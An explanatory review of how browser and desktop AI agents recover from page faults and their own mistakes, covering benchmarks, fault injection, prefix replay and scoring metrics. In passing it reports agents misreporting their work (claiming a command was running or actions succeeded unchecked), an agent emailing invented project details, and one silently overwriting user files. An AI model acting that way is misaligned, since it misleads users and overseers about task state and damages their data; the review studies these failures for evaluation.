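# How Browser and Desktop Agents Recover from Page Changes and Their Own Wrong Actions

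## How these agents work and what counts as recovery

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites as a person would, by looking at the page, clicking, typing and scrolling. A desktop agent, which many papers call a "computer-use agent", does the same with a whole computer, so it can also edit a spreadsheet, move files or, in many set-ups, run commands in a terminal. Both rely on a large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. A user gives an instruction, such as "order this desk lamp and send it to my office", and the agent works through the steps until it stops.

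When an agent is buying something online, the shop may have moved its checkout button, a pop-up may cover the page, or the agent may pick the wrong address and carry on. Recovery loosely means completing the task correctly after such a problem. Researchers who measure recovery define it quite differently, though, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

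### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the computer only through a surrounding program, often called the harness. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who run its Claude models this way, explains the cycle. The program sends the model the task and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more requests, such as a left click at a given pixel. The program performs them in order on a virtual machine and returns the results. The model then either requests more actions or answers in plain text, which ends the run. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same loop for OpenAI models.

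In Anthropic's version, only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image. For a click, the program can return "OK", which means only that the click took place. The model can also bundle several actions into one turn (click, type, then take a screenshot), so it types before seeing what the click did. If an action in the bundle fails outright, the program skips the rest and reports the failure to the model, but a successful click on the wrong button triggers no such report. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had worked without checking, and suggests a prompt that requires a screenshot and a one-sentence verdict after each step. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts. A single script can hold a chain of actions with loops and conditions, which can allow even more clicks between looks at the screen.

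Agents see the page in one of three forms, or a mixture of them. A screenshot is a grid of pixels. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the page's code as a tree of elements. The accessibility tree is a shorter tree based on the DOM that lists each relevant element with its role, its text and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all three and numbers the elements, so an agent can ask to click element 1582, labelled "Add to Cart", without working out where the button is on the screen. An agent with only a screenshot has to work out which pixels to click.

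*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because accessibility data varies by application and can be incomplete or absent. Whether an agent relies on screenshots or accessibility data affects which faults disrupt it. If a button moves but keeps its label, an agent that clicks coordinates from an old screenshot will miss it, while one that selects from a labelled list may be unaffected.

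### What the screen leaves out

Take an invented shop with two saved addresses, and an agent whose instruction says to send the lamp to the office. Its action log so far:

```
1  click  "Add to basket"
2  click  "Checkout"
3  click  "Home, 14 Mill Lane"
4  click  "Continue"
5  click  "Standard delivery"
6  click  "Continue"
```

At step 3 the agent chooses the wrong address, but the next screenshot shows only a ticked box beside a plausible address. The page after step 4 offers delivery speeds and looks the same whichever address the agent chose. If the agent had instead clicked "Returns policy" at step 2, the next screenshot would have shown the returns policy, making the error visible to any model that looked. A wrong saved value is a hidden error because it sits in the shop's database. The agent can catch it only if a later page shows the address and the agent compares it with its instruction.

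Recovery researchers define a machine's state as more than what a screenshot shows. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for desktop agents, defines the state as the machine's application databases, files and user interface, only part of which is visible in a screenshot. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits every state into a hidden component and an observation, and gives the example of a configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays identical. This is why OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success.

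Hu and colleagues collected real agent failures. In one, EvoCUA-32B, an open-source agent model, counted nine award categories in a document that had ten and ordered nine trophies. In another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events in a shared web calendar but opened the desktop's calendar program by mistake. All five events appeared on screen, but none were in the shared calendar.

Errors like these can go unnoticed for many steps. The team labelled 619 failed runs, and in 602 of them the error became evident before the recording ended. The median delay was 17 steps, and in 361 runs the evidence first appeared at the last step. The researchers built these long workflows by chaining shorter tasks, with each task's output feeding the next, so a mistake in one can carry into later ones. Most errors would show up sooner in a shorter task, such as a three-page checkout.

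The delay matters because most harnesses pass the model only the latest screenshots, 20 in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Once the screenshot of the address page has dropped out, the wrong address is still in effect, and an agent that later notices something odd has to infer the mistake from its consequences.

Agents also have a step budget, a cap on how much they may do before the harness stops them. Some cap is necessary because an agent can get stuck. In another of the CUA-Recovery cases, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. The prompt stayed empty while the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until its budget ran out. But recovery also takes steps, so a tight budget can make an agent fail while it is repairing its mistake. Budgets are hard to compare between tests because they use different units. The sample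 loop in Anthropic's guide counts rounds, each of which may contain several actions, and one of OpenAI's stops after 20 responses, each of which may carry a script.

### Tasks with an automatic checker

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from benchmarks. A benchmark of this kind is a fixed set of tasks, an environment that the tester can reset, and a checker: a program that inspects what the agent did to the machine and decides whether it completed the task. Two of them recur throughout this field:

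- OSWorld, in which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, set 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop and wrote scripts that read files, cookies and settings to check the result.
- WebArena, in which Zhou and colleagues set 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with programs that query the sites' databases and pages, or compare the agent's answer with a reference.

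Such a checker does not prescribe a route. If the lamp is on its way to the office, the agent passes, however it got there. And because the program can look in the database, it can catch a hidden error that no screenshot shows. Checkers have mistakes of their own, however. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports its web results on WebArena-Verified, a re-release whose maintainers audited the tasks and reference answers and switched to deterministic evaluation. (The original handed some free-text answers to GPT-4 to judge.)

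### Four responses to the wrong address

After step 6 the agent is on the order review page, which reads "Deliver to: Home, 14 Mill Lane". Its log can continue in four ways from here.

| Response | Log from step 7 | Order placed at step |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | go back; go back; click "Office"; "Continue"; "Standard delivery"; "Continue"; "Place order" | 13 |
| Forward repair | click "Change" beside the address; "Office"; "Save"; "Place order" | 10 |
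| Restarting | open basket; remove lamp; open lamp's page; "Add to basket"; "Checkout"; "Office"; "Continue"; "Standard delivery"; "Continue"; "Place order" | 16 |
| Pressing on | "Place order" | 7 |

Backtracking means returning to an earlier state, by any route, before continuing. In a log it usually appears as a jump to a page the agent has already visited, followed by actions that repeat earlier ones. Forward repair means correcting the damage from the current state, so the log instead shows the agent opening a control it has not used before and changing a value. Restarting means discarding all progress and beginning again, whether the agent cleans up after itself, as here, or the tester resets the machine. Pressing on means continuing as if nothing had gone wrong. It is the hardest to spot in a log, since step 7 is exactly what an agent with the correct address would have done. The actions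 also don't show whether the agent knew about the error, so a tester has to check its written reasoning. An agent's error awareness is the share of cases in which it says, in its reasoning or its output, that something earlier went wrong.

The step counts are made up, but they show how a step limit can determine which repair succeeds. Under the 15-step limit that Xie and colleagues used in 2024, the restart fails in this shop and the other two repairs succeed. In a real comparison, Bang and colleagues took OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, put the machine back into various earlier states and let the model try again up to five times. Resuming partway through succeeded more often than starting over, with the largest advantage when the model had few tries. The experimenters restored the states themselves, so the result shows the benefit of a perfect return but not whether an agent can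 manage one.

Returning to an earlier page may also leave the agent's changes in place on the server. For example, the browser's back button may bring up the address page while the shop's server still holds the home address. Once the agent has clicked "Place order", there is also an order in the shop's system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, separates three things that people call rollback: reverting a fact the agent itself stored, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect already committed outside, such as a payment or a deletion. A placed order needs the third kind, which requires the shop's cooperation.

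Papers differ on which of these responses count as recovery. *WebRollback* (2025) adds a critic module that looks at each action's result and chooses between "continue" and "back". An agent that fixes the address from the review page would be labelled "continue", as would one that hasn't noticed the mistake. Bang and colleagues count a recovery only when the agent restores a particular earlier state. They check that the screen matches and that the remaining actions of a successful recording, replayed from there, still complete the task. Forward repair would fail this test even if the right parcel were going to the right office. Hu and colleagues score completion of the whole task and accept any route. The same behavior could therefore produce a low recovery rate under one definition and a high one under another.

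### Two families of fault

The problems agents must recover from also fall into two kinds. A page-side fault is a change or failure of the interface that the agent did not cause, such as a moved button, a pop-up, or a page that fails to load. An inherited error is a wrong action already recorded in the history and reflected in the machine's state when the tested agent takes over. The term also covers an agent's own earlier errors, as when Hu and colleagues give each agent its own recorded failures and let it continue without a warning.

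For inherited errors, the root-cause action is the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. In the shop example, this is step 3. Takeover depth is the number of steps between the root-cause action and the takeover, so an agent that takes over after step 6 starts at depth 3.

Recovering from a page-side fault and recovering from an inherited error require different abilities. After a page-side fault, the agent's earlier work is usually still good and the evidence of trouble tends to be on the screen, whereas an agent with an inherited error has to doubt work that looks finished. Results on pop-ups are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles wrong addresses. A page-side fault can also cause an agent error, because the page can change between the model's decision and the click. If a shop reorders its address list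 at that point, an unguarded agent can save the wrong address and then have a hidden error to deal with. OpenAI's sample code guards against this by measuring the control's position again just before clicking and refusing to click if it has moved.

In either family, the overall success rate combines two abilities, avoiding mistakes and repairing them. Suppose agent A makes a serious mistake in 20 of 100 orders and repairs none of them, while agent B makes a serious mistake in 50 of 100 and repairs 30. If nothing else goes wrong, both score 80%. Their post-error success, the share of runs with an error in which the agent still completes the whole task, is 0% for A and 60% for B. To measure this, a tester has to know which runs contained an error, either by introducing it or by finding it in the logs.

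An agent can also pass a check while leaving damage unrepaired. If it notices too late that it sent an order to the home address, it might place a second order to the office and leave the first on its way to Mill Lane. A checker that only looks for a lamp order with the office address would pass it. Bang and colleagues mention a similar case in file management, in which an agent finishes organising a directory but silently overwrites files that the user wanted to keep. To catch such cases, the checker must also look for changes that should not have happened.

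## Setting up a recovery test and scoring it

Inserting errors deliberately is the surest way to know which runs contain one. Testers commonly use four methods, each suited to different faults.

### Inserting the fault

The lightest method is a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the website and can alter the traffic. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) uses mitmproxy, an open-source tool, to decrypt the site's response, run a script that can delay it, replace it with an error page or add a pop-up, and encrypt it again for the browser. Neither the agent nor the site needs changes, so the method also works on benchmarks whose code is closed. The browser receives a real page, so the agent can click on whatever the script added and the run continues to its end. Earlier pop-up tests, as Kara and colleagues describe them, edited only the agent's screenshot and accessibility tree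 and stopped after the first click. But a proxy can't change data on the site's server, such as by putting a wrong address in a shop's database, and it can't alter a desktop spreadsheet, which has no web traffic.

A tester can change the site itself by working on a copy, such as the shop or the forum in WebArena. The tester can rename a button, add a page to the checkout or alter a saved record, then reset everything before the next run. A copy takes work to build and may be simpler and more predictable than a live site. Hu and colleagues list several benchmarks that rely on designed disturbances, including StressWeb, which tests web agents.

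Some faults happen only because the page changes between when the agent looks at it and when it clicks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but invalid on the screen it acted on. This separates faults caused by page changes from the agent's own errors, because a click that was already wrong on the screen the agent saw isn't stale. To apply the definition, a tester has to save both screens for every click.

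Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, log four events: the page changes, a new screenshot becomes available to the agent, the agent's choice becomes final, and the click reaches the application. Depending on their order, the agent can

- miss evidence that vanished before any screenshot caught it,
- act on an old screenshot although a newer one was available,
- make a correct choice that the page invalidates before the click arrives, or
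- click correctly but after the deadline.

In two of the runs, a notification disappeared before the click, which came 400 milliseconds after the screenshot both times. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent's choice was final, so delivering the click faster would have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the choice was final, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

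One test bed runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the page holds still while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent receives changing screenshots, but a correct response stays valid until the agent acts. In Live, the page keeps changing while the agent thinks, so a correct response can expire. One agent succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs. The screenshots came on the same schedule in both, so the gap came from responses expiring rather than from the changing images. In another task, the agent had to click a drifting balloon. At the higher speeds, aiming the click at the balloon's latest position instead of its original one raised success from 0% to 100%, with the same model and response time. A failure on a timed fault can therefore come from the harness, and a tester should rule that out before blaming the model. It also helps to time the change from the agent's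 own screenshot. If a shop's page reorders its address list two seconds after loading, a model that answers in one second never meets the fault.

To test recovery from a wrong action already taken, testers use prefix replay, which recreates a state by rerunning recorded actions from the initial state. The harness restores the machine, repeats the recorded clicks and keystrokes, including the wrong one, and hands control to the agent, along with the instruction, the history and the current screen. Replay needs no model calls, so only the steps after the takeover incur model costs. Hu and colleagues estimate $1.41 per takeover with Claude Opus 4.8.

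### Whose error it is, and what the agent knows

With prefix replay, the tester also has to decide whose mistakes to replay. Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own failures, which matches what it would face in real use but means that agents are tested on different cases. GPT 5.5 had 69 takeover states and OpenCUA-72B had 683, and the few tasks that a strong agent fails are probably the harder ones. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead collected wrong prefixes from 12 agents and gave every tested agent the same cases. This makes the comparison fairer, although some tested agents, such as OpenCUA-32B, were also sources and so faced some of their own mistakes.

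A third option is to introduce an artificial error. Bang and colleagues stop a successful run partway and let a separate policy steer the machine off course, so the tester knows which good state the agent could return to. But artificial errors may differ in kind from real ones. Among the real failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, 57.3% had a planning or perception error as their root cause. In GUI-Reflection, a dataset with injected errors, an estimated 71.2% of the errors were execution errors, such as a click in the wrong place. Bu and colleagues found planning errors much harder to recover from than execution errors, so a test made mostly of injected misclicks will probably produce recovery rates that are too high.

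Both teams that replay real failures present the earlier steps as the agent's own history, in its usual format, so the agent has no special reason to distrust them. If the tester said that someone else had done those steps, the task would be closer to reviewing a colleague's work.

The agent can receive no warning, a general notice that something earlier went wrong, or a description of the state to restore. Giving no warning tests both noticing and repairing the error, while a general notice mostly tests repair. Hu and colleagues wrote prompts for both of these conditions, and their notice mentions serious errors in the preceding steps but not their location or type. Bang and colleagues also tried the third, giving a recovery agent a screenshot of the target state and some context about what the screenshot can't show. Recovery success rose more than tenfold compared with an unprompted agent.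 A recovery rate therefore means little unless the warning condition is reported with it.

Even with "no warning", the agents tested by Hu and colleagues had different standing instructions about checking their work. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were told to check the outcome after every step. Kimi-K3, OpenCUA-72B and EvoCUA-32B were told only to verify their output before finishing, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B received neither instruction. Differences in error awareness therefore reflect the prompts as well as the models.

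### Checks before the results count

A tester needs some extra runs that say nothing about recovery directly but without which the recovery runs are hard to interpret:

1. A clean start on the same tasks, with the same step budget and the same number of repetitions.
2. A run with the machinery on and the fault off. For a proxy, this means passing traffic through unchanged. For prefix replay, it means replaying a correct prefix and handing over.
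3. A completed repair from the fault state, by a person or a script.

Kara and colleagues ran both a no-proxy condition and a proxy without faults, so they could separate the effects of the proxy from those of the fault. In prefix replay tests, the meaning of "depth 0" is worth checking, because Bu and colleagues describe it in one place as the root-cause action with no further steps and in another as a prefix with only correct steps. The first would be a recovery test and the second a control.

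The third check is easy to skip, but the definition of a root-cause action guarantees only that the task was solvable just before the error. In one failure that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT 5.5 emailed invented project details to a colleague and could not unsend the message. Their training data includes only states from which a model, given hints, completed the task. Their rules for test states require a faithful replay and human confirmation of the error, but not a completed repair, so some of the recorded failures may have been unavoidable. A proxy can also make a task impossible. If its rule matches every request for the checkout page, every refresh returns the same error page.

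Replaying the same clicks doesn't always leave the machine in the same state, because a software update or notification can interfere. Two of the teams turned off updates and notifications and had people confirm the replayed states. Bang and colleagues replay each successful run several times and keep it only if every replay completes the task.

The clean-start runs have to cover the same tasks as the runs after an error, so published figures are easy to misuse. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start and at most 25.5% after an error. Dividing the second figure by the first would not give its retained success, because the first comes from a benchmark of mostly shorter tasks and the second from long workflows made by chaining those tasks together, including only workflows that GPT 5.5 had already failed.

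The best control for testing a recovery aid is a run continued from the same state without the aid. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) tested a monitor that runs beside an agent, detects trouble such as repeated actions and inserts advice. The study split 200 runs at the point where the monitor was about to step in, then continued each run once with the advice and once without. The agent got past the immediate problem in 121 cases with advice and 67 without. The paired results are more informative than these totals, with 66 runs recovering only with advice and 12 only without it. On the final task score, the branch with advice did better in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101. The monitor's own verifier judged the immediate recoveries, so the final scores are the safer evidence.

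### Faults from the first page and faults that arrive later

If the checkout button is in an unusual place from the start, the agent has to find it but has nothing to revise, because it has never seen the button anywhere else. If the button moves after the agent has visited the basket, the old position is in the agent's history and perhaps in its plan. Only the second case tests whether the agent gives up an assumption, so any table of results needs separate rows for the two cases.

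The proxy rules that Kara and colleagues wrote can produce both, and can trigger the fault at a particular address, on the first visit to a page, on the k-th visit, on every k-th visit or at random points. Tying the fault to a page is usually better than tying it to a step number, since one agent may be at the checkout on step 5 while another is still searching for lamps.

When a fault is set to fire partway through a run, some runs may never reach it. Suppose it fires on the second visit to the checkout page and 30 of 100 runs never get that far. Counting successes over all 100 runs allows a direct comparison with the clean start but dilutes the effect of the fault. Counting only the 70 exposed runs gives the effect on runs that met the fault, but those runs were already going well enough to reach it, or badly enough to need a second visit. It's best to log every exposure and report both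 results.

### The scores

Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks an agent completes from a clean start and $p_f$ the share it completes with the fault.

- The drop in success is $p_0 - p_f$, in percentage points.
- Retained success is $p_f / p_0$.
- Error awareness is $n_{\text{aware}} / n_{\text{error}}$, where $n_{\text{error}}$ counts the runs that contain an error and $n_{\text{aware}}$ those in which the agent says so.
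- Post-error success is $n_{\text{completed}} / n_{\text{error}}$, where $n_{\text{completed}}$ counts the runs with an error that still end in success. If the tester inserts an error into every run, this equals $p_f$.
- Partial credit for one run is $\sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$, where $c_j$ is 1 if the run meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight.
- Success in any of $k$ runs is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts. Success in all of $k$ runs is the share that it completes every time.

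An agent can be much more likely to succeed at least once in several tries than to succeed every time. If it has a 50% chance on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in three tries with probability $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, and all three times with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Hu and colleagues report Pass@3, which counts success in any of three runs. Bu and colleagues report a similarly named but stricter measure, All-Pass@4, which requires success in all four runs.

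### One hundred lamp orders

In the invented shop, two agents, C and D, each attempt the same 100 different orders from a clean start. Each agent then takes over every order at the review page, where the home address is already saved by mistake, and gets no warning about the error. A correct order earns one point for the right lamp, two for the office address and one for the right delivery speed.

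Agent C completes 80 orders from a clean start and 48 after the error. It loses 35 orders that it had completed from a clean start and gains 3 that it had failed. Gains are possible because the takeover skips the early steps, where the agent might have made a mistake. Agent D completes 50 and 40, with 14 lost and 4 gained. When C fails after the error, it always sends the lamp to the home address, which earns half the points. D sends 20 lamps to the wrong address and abandons 40 orders, and the abandoned orders earn nothing. The tester then repeats every takeover twice, and each agent's average stays the same. C completes 25 orders all three times and 75 at least once, while D completes 34 all three times and 47 at least once.

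For a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval is about $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The drop is measured by running the same tasks twice, so its interval depends on the number of lost tasks $b$ and gained tasks $c$ and is $(b-c)/n \pm 1.96\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$. For retained success, the interval runs from the ratio divided by $\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{(b+c)/(n_0 n_f)}\right)$ to the ratio multiplied by it, where $n_0$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of tasks completed without and with the error.

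| Score | Agent C | Agent D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-start success | 80% (72–88) | 50% (40–60) | C |
| Post-error success | 48% (38–58) | 40% (30–50) | C |
| Drop in success | 32 points (22–42) | 10 points (2–18) | D |
| Retained success | 60% (49–73) | 80% (66–96) | D |
| Error awareness | 30% (21–39) | 45% (35–55) | D |
| Partial credit | 74% | 50% | C |
| Success in any of 3 runs | 75% (67–83) | 47% (37–57) | C |
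| Success in all of 3 runs | 25% (17–33) | 34% (25–43) | D |

C completes more orders after an error, but D retains a larger share of its success rate without the error. If a fraction $f$ of orders contains this error, C completes $80 - 32f$ percent of them and D completes $50 - 10f$ percent. C is ahead for every $f$ between 0 and 1, so it is the better choice for a shopper. Retained success is useful for finding where an agent loses its ability, but it is a poor basis for choosing an agent, because one that completes few orders without errors can easily retain most of its success rate.

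A shopper who minds wrong parcels more than missing ones may still prefer D, which sends 20 lamps to the wrong address where C sends 52. Partial credit hides this difference because it gives half the points for a lamp sent to the wrong address and none for an abandoned order. An agent that pressed on in all 100 cases would score 50%, the same as D, without repairing any orders. Because partial credit can include points for work that was already right at the takeover, a tester should also publish the score of an agent that always presses on.

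The 8-point gap in post-error success has a margin of error of about ±14 points if the two agents' results are independent, so 100 tasks are too few to show which agent is better on that score. The 9-point gap in success in all three runs is just as uncertain. The 22-point gap between the two drops has a margin of ±13 points and is probably real.

Published rankings can also change with the metric. On OSWorld, Bu and colleagues report a higher average success rate for Qwen3-VL-Flash (41.6%) than for Qwen3-VL-Plus (35.2%), but the share of tasks completed in all four runs is higher for Plus (24.5%) than for Flash (22.1%). They reran Plus to get its average but apparently took Flash's from elsewhere, so different set-ups may explain part of the reversal.

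Small samples also make success rates uncertain. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had 139 takeover states across six depths, an average of 23 per depth, and its success was 0.0% at three of them. The simple interval above has zero width at 0%, which is wrong because the true rate could be higher. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at $3/n$, so no successes in 23 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The spread that Ji and colleagues report comes from five repeated runs on the same tasks, so it measures how much the agent varies but not how much the result would change with other tasks.

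### What distorts a rate

A step limit can make recovery rates fall as the takeover point gets later. Bu and colleagues allow 50 steps including the replayed prefix, so an agent that takes over at step 40 has ten left, and some of any decline with takeover depth comes from having fewer steps. Hu and colleagues avoid this by giving every agent up to 100 further steps after the takeover, but that can make recovery too easy. In 12.7% of the failures they labelled, the root cause was that the original agent ran out of steps, and in another 10.8% it was that the agent stopped too early. An agent that takes over such a run with a fresh budget may be able to finish just by carrying on, with nothing to undo. Testers can report these cases separately.

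Task selection can raise or lower the recovery rate. Bang and colleagues build their cases from runs that the agent completed and that replay reliably, which excludes tasks the agent can't do and programs that behave erratically. That is reasonable for isolating recovery, but the rate probably won't hold for harder tasks.

Choosing tasks by a single clean success can make an agent appear to lose performance to faults even when none were inserted. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. It completes about 80 in one clean run, and about 64 of those 80 in a second. Its "retained success" is therefore 80%. Choosing the tasks with one set of clean runs and measuring $p_0$ with another solves this.

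The mix of failures can also change with depth. The test set of Hu and colleagues has 602 states at depth 0 and only 231 at depth 25, because many runs end, or their error becomes obvious, before then. The cases left at depth 25 are the ones that develop slowly. A fair curve over depth would use only failures that are available at every depth.

Converting histories between agents' formats can also distort the results. OpenCUA-72B writes its actions as Python code, while EvoCUA-32B writes structured requests with coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid. To hand one agent's wrong prefix to another, the harness has to convert every step to a shared format and back. Bu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that the conversion is the same at every depth for a given agent, so that agent's trend across depths remains valid. Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because an agent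 may do badly simply because the log format is unfamiliar. The correct-prefix control would reveal this problem. If an agent finishes less often from a converted correct prefix than from a clean start, the conversion is probably hurting its performance.

Finally, a language model often does the scoring. To score error awareness, Bu and colleagues had a model read only the agent's first thought after the takeover, while Hu and colleagues used the first three. Both would count an agent that catches the wrong address ten steps later as unaware. Within those limits, the scoring seems reliable. On 200 samples from three agents, the model judge used by Bu and colleagues matched human judgments at least 96% of the time.

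Judging whether the task is complete is harder. Hu and colleagues compared their judge with people on 80 tasks from two agents. People passed 25.0% of the tasks and the judge passed 18.8%. The judge never passed a task that people had failed, but it wrongly failed some that they had passed. It was stricter with EvoCUA-32B, wrongly failing four of 37 tasks, than with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where it wrongly failed one of 43.

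The same team also used a program to verify individual runs, and the program's results don't fit the judge's. For one agent, the program accepted 31.1% of the runs in which the agent hadn't noticed the error and 34.7% of those in which it had. Yet no agent scored above 25.5% when the judge counted success in any of three runs. That score can't be lower than the average for single runs, so the two graders evidently disagree about many runs.

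### A hard case: Mind2Web Replay

Mind2Web is a collection of recorded website tasks in which annotators marked the correct action at every step. In the original test, a model predicts the next action on each recorded page and has no chance to recover from a mistake. Ji and colleagues turned it into an interactive test, Mind2Web Replay, which they describe as measuring feedback-driven recovery. The agent sees a list containing the correct elements and up to 30 wrong ones. If it picks a correct element, the right operation and the right value, it moves to the next recorded page. Otherwise it stays on the same page, receives feedback based on the annotation and can try again while its budget lasts. The score for a task with $N$ steps is $C/N$, where $C$ is the number of steps the agent completes in order before the run ends.

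In the lamp example, the agent would click "Home, 14 Mill Lane" at step 3 and the test would reject the click. The agent would still be on the address page, with no address saved, and the rejection would show that its choice was wrong. It could then pick the office and finish with a perfect score.

This counts as recovery only under a generous definition, in which the agent makes an error and then completes the task. The wrong action never took effect, so the agent has no damaged state to repair and no earlier page to return to. It also doesn't have to notice its mistakes, because the environment reports each one at once. Compared with an inherited error, this is a takeover at depth 0 in which someone else has already undone the damage and a warning gives the exact location of the error. The test can also reject actions that would have worked on a live site. If the annotator used the search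 box and the agent opens the lamp category, the test counts an error, though a shopper would see nothing wrong with that choice.

The results show how well an agent uses immediate correction. Qwen3.5-9B completed 42.0% of the steps on average and 32 of 100 tasks in full. With the Sentry monitor, it reached 73.6% and 55 tasks. This large gain doesn't show that the agent would have noticed or corrected a wrong address on the review page. With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the ranking of two rival monitors depends on the score used. AgentFixer has the higher average completion, 75.3% against 74.0%, while AgentGuard has more fully completed tasks, 68 against 62.

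Sentry's overall recovery rate, 81.7% of 939 detected failures across four benchmarks, combines more than one kind of failure. The monitor resolved 92.6% of invalid actions, but recovery there only means that the environment accepts the corrected action. It resolved 64.0% of failures where the agent was stuck or going in circles.

WebShop, another of the four benchmarks, is a simulated shop where actions do take effect and a misguided recovery can make things worse. In one run, the agent had correctly selected a product's options, but the page looked unchanged, so AgentGuard warned the agent that it was making no progress. The agent left the page, lost the selections and bought the item without them.

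## Testing with altered layouts and controls

In that WebShop run, a click had worked but the page looked as if it hadn't. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates the opposite problem, with buttons that ignore an ordinary click. This is one of six ways it alters a website while keeping the tasks the same, so each altered run can be compared with a run on the unaltered site.

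### One clean site and six altered ones

The researchers wrote 149 tasks, and an automated pipeline then built ten websites around them, including a shop, a calendar, an email client and a ride-hailing service. People checked the sites and corrected small faults. Every task runs on the clean site and on six altered versions:

- Page-code noise splits up text in the page's code, adds hidden and decoy elements, and changes attributes that an agent could use to find a button.
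- Distorted layout changes the size of text, rotates elements and shifts them around.
- Failing actions give a click or a text entry a 35% chance of doing nothing.
- Pop-ups interrupt the task with windows whose wording and buttons vary, and the agent has to deal with each one before it can carry on.
- Double click with notice makes some controls respond only to a double click, and text on the page explains this.
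- Double click without notice applies the same rule but leaves out the text. A single click selects the control without activating it.

Failing actions and pop-ups occur during the run, while the other four alterations are in place throughout. The double-click rule covers only some controls, so an agent may click through three pages normally before reaching a button that doesn't respond to a single click. But none of the six versions changes something the agent has already seen, for example by moving the checkout button between two visits to the basket.

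Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all released in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. At each step, the model received the page's code, the three latest screenshots and the full history of its actions and their outcomes. It had up to 100 steps and could end the run earlier by declaring the task done or impossible. Computer science graduate students did the same tasks for comparison.

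Scripts check the page after every action for milestones, such as reaching a certain page or filling in a form correctly. The score is the share of milestones the agent reaches. Because this gives partial credit, the share of tasks that agents completed is probably lower.

| Version of the site | When the alteration acts | Checkpoints passed, mean of 8 models | Steps per run, mean of 8 models | Steps per run, people |
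|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | n/a | 53.9% | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Page-code noise | Throughout | 49.9% | 63.5 | 7.0 |
| Failing actions | During the run | 46.2% | 66.5 | 10.3 |
| Distorted layout | Throughout | 45.8% | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | During the run | 43.0% | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Double click, with notice | Throughout, on some controls | 31.3% | 87.0 | 7.8 |
| Double click, without notice | Throughout, on some controls | 26.2% | 90.7 | 7.7 |

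The means are simple averages of the scores that Bai and colleagues list for each model. Their text gives 54.3% for the clean sites, but the scores in their table average 53.9%. People passed every checkpoint in all seven versions, so the alterations don't make the tasks impossible.

With 149 tasks, one model's score in one version has a margin of error of up to about 8 points either way, so gaps of a few points mean little unless they recur across models. All eight models scored lower with pop-ups than with failing actions. Distorted layout and failing actions were about equally hard, with each the harder of the two for four models. Every model had its two lowest scores on the two double-click versions.

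The human step counts are a rough guide to how few steps recovery can take. If 35% of actions fail at random and a person retries each one until it works, a 7-step task should take $7 / 0.65$, or about 10.8 steps. The students took 10.3. Under the double-click rule they needed less than one extra step per task, so a single dead click was apparently enough to make them try something else. The comparison may favor people, though, because a student who works out the rule on one task can remember it on the next, while an agent starts each run without that memory.

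Even on the unaltered sites, the agents took 62 steps on tasks that people finished in 7, and they passed only about half of the checkpoints. An alteration can only ruin a run that would otherwise have gone well, so the drops in points would probably be different for a stronger agent.

### Repeating a click that does nothing

Without a notice, runs under the double-click rule averaged 90.7 of the 100 steps allowed, and Claude Haiku 4.5's runs averaged 97.7. For Haiku's average to be that high, at least 95% of its runs must have gone past step 50, on tasks that took people about eight steps.

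Bai and colleagues also counted the runs in which an agent took exactly the same action twice in a row. This happened in 58.4% of runs on the clean sites and in about 96% under the double-click rule, with or without the notice. A repeat isn't always a mistake, since scrolling down twice also counts. The longest unbroken series of identical actions was 54 on the clean sites, 65 with the notice and 92 without it, which is nearly all the actions an agent was allowed.

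Repeating a click that did nothing makes sense when actions fail at random, and 83.2% of runs with failing actions contained a repeat. If the control needs a double-click, the agent has to double-click instead, but the first failed click looks the same in both cases. Counting failures would help the agent tell the two apart. If each click has a 35% chance of failing, five failures in a row should happen only about once in 190 attempts ($0.35^5 \approx 0.005$). A single click on a double-click control also leaves it selected, which is another clue.

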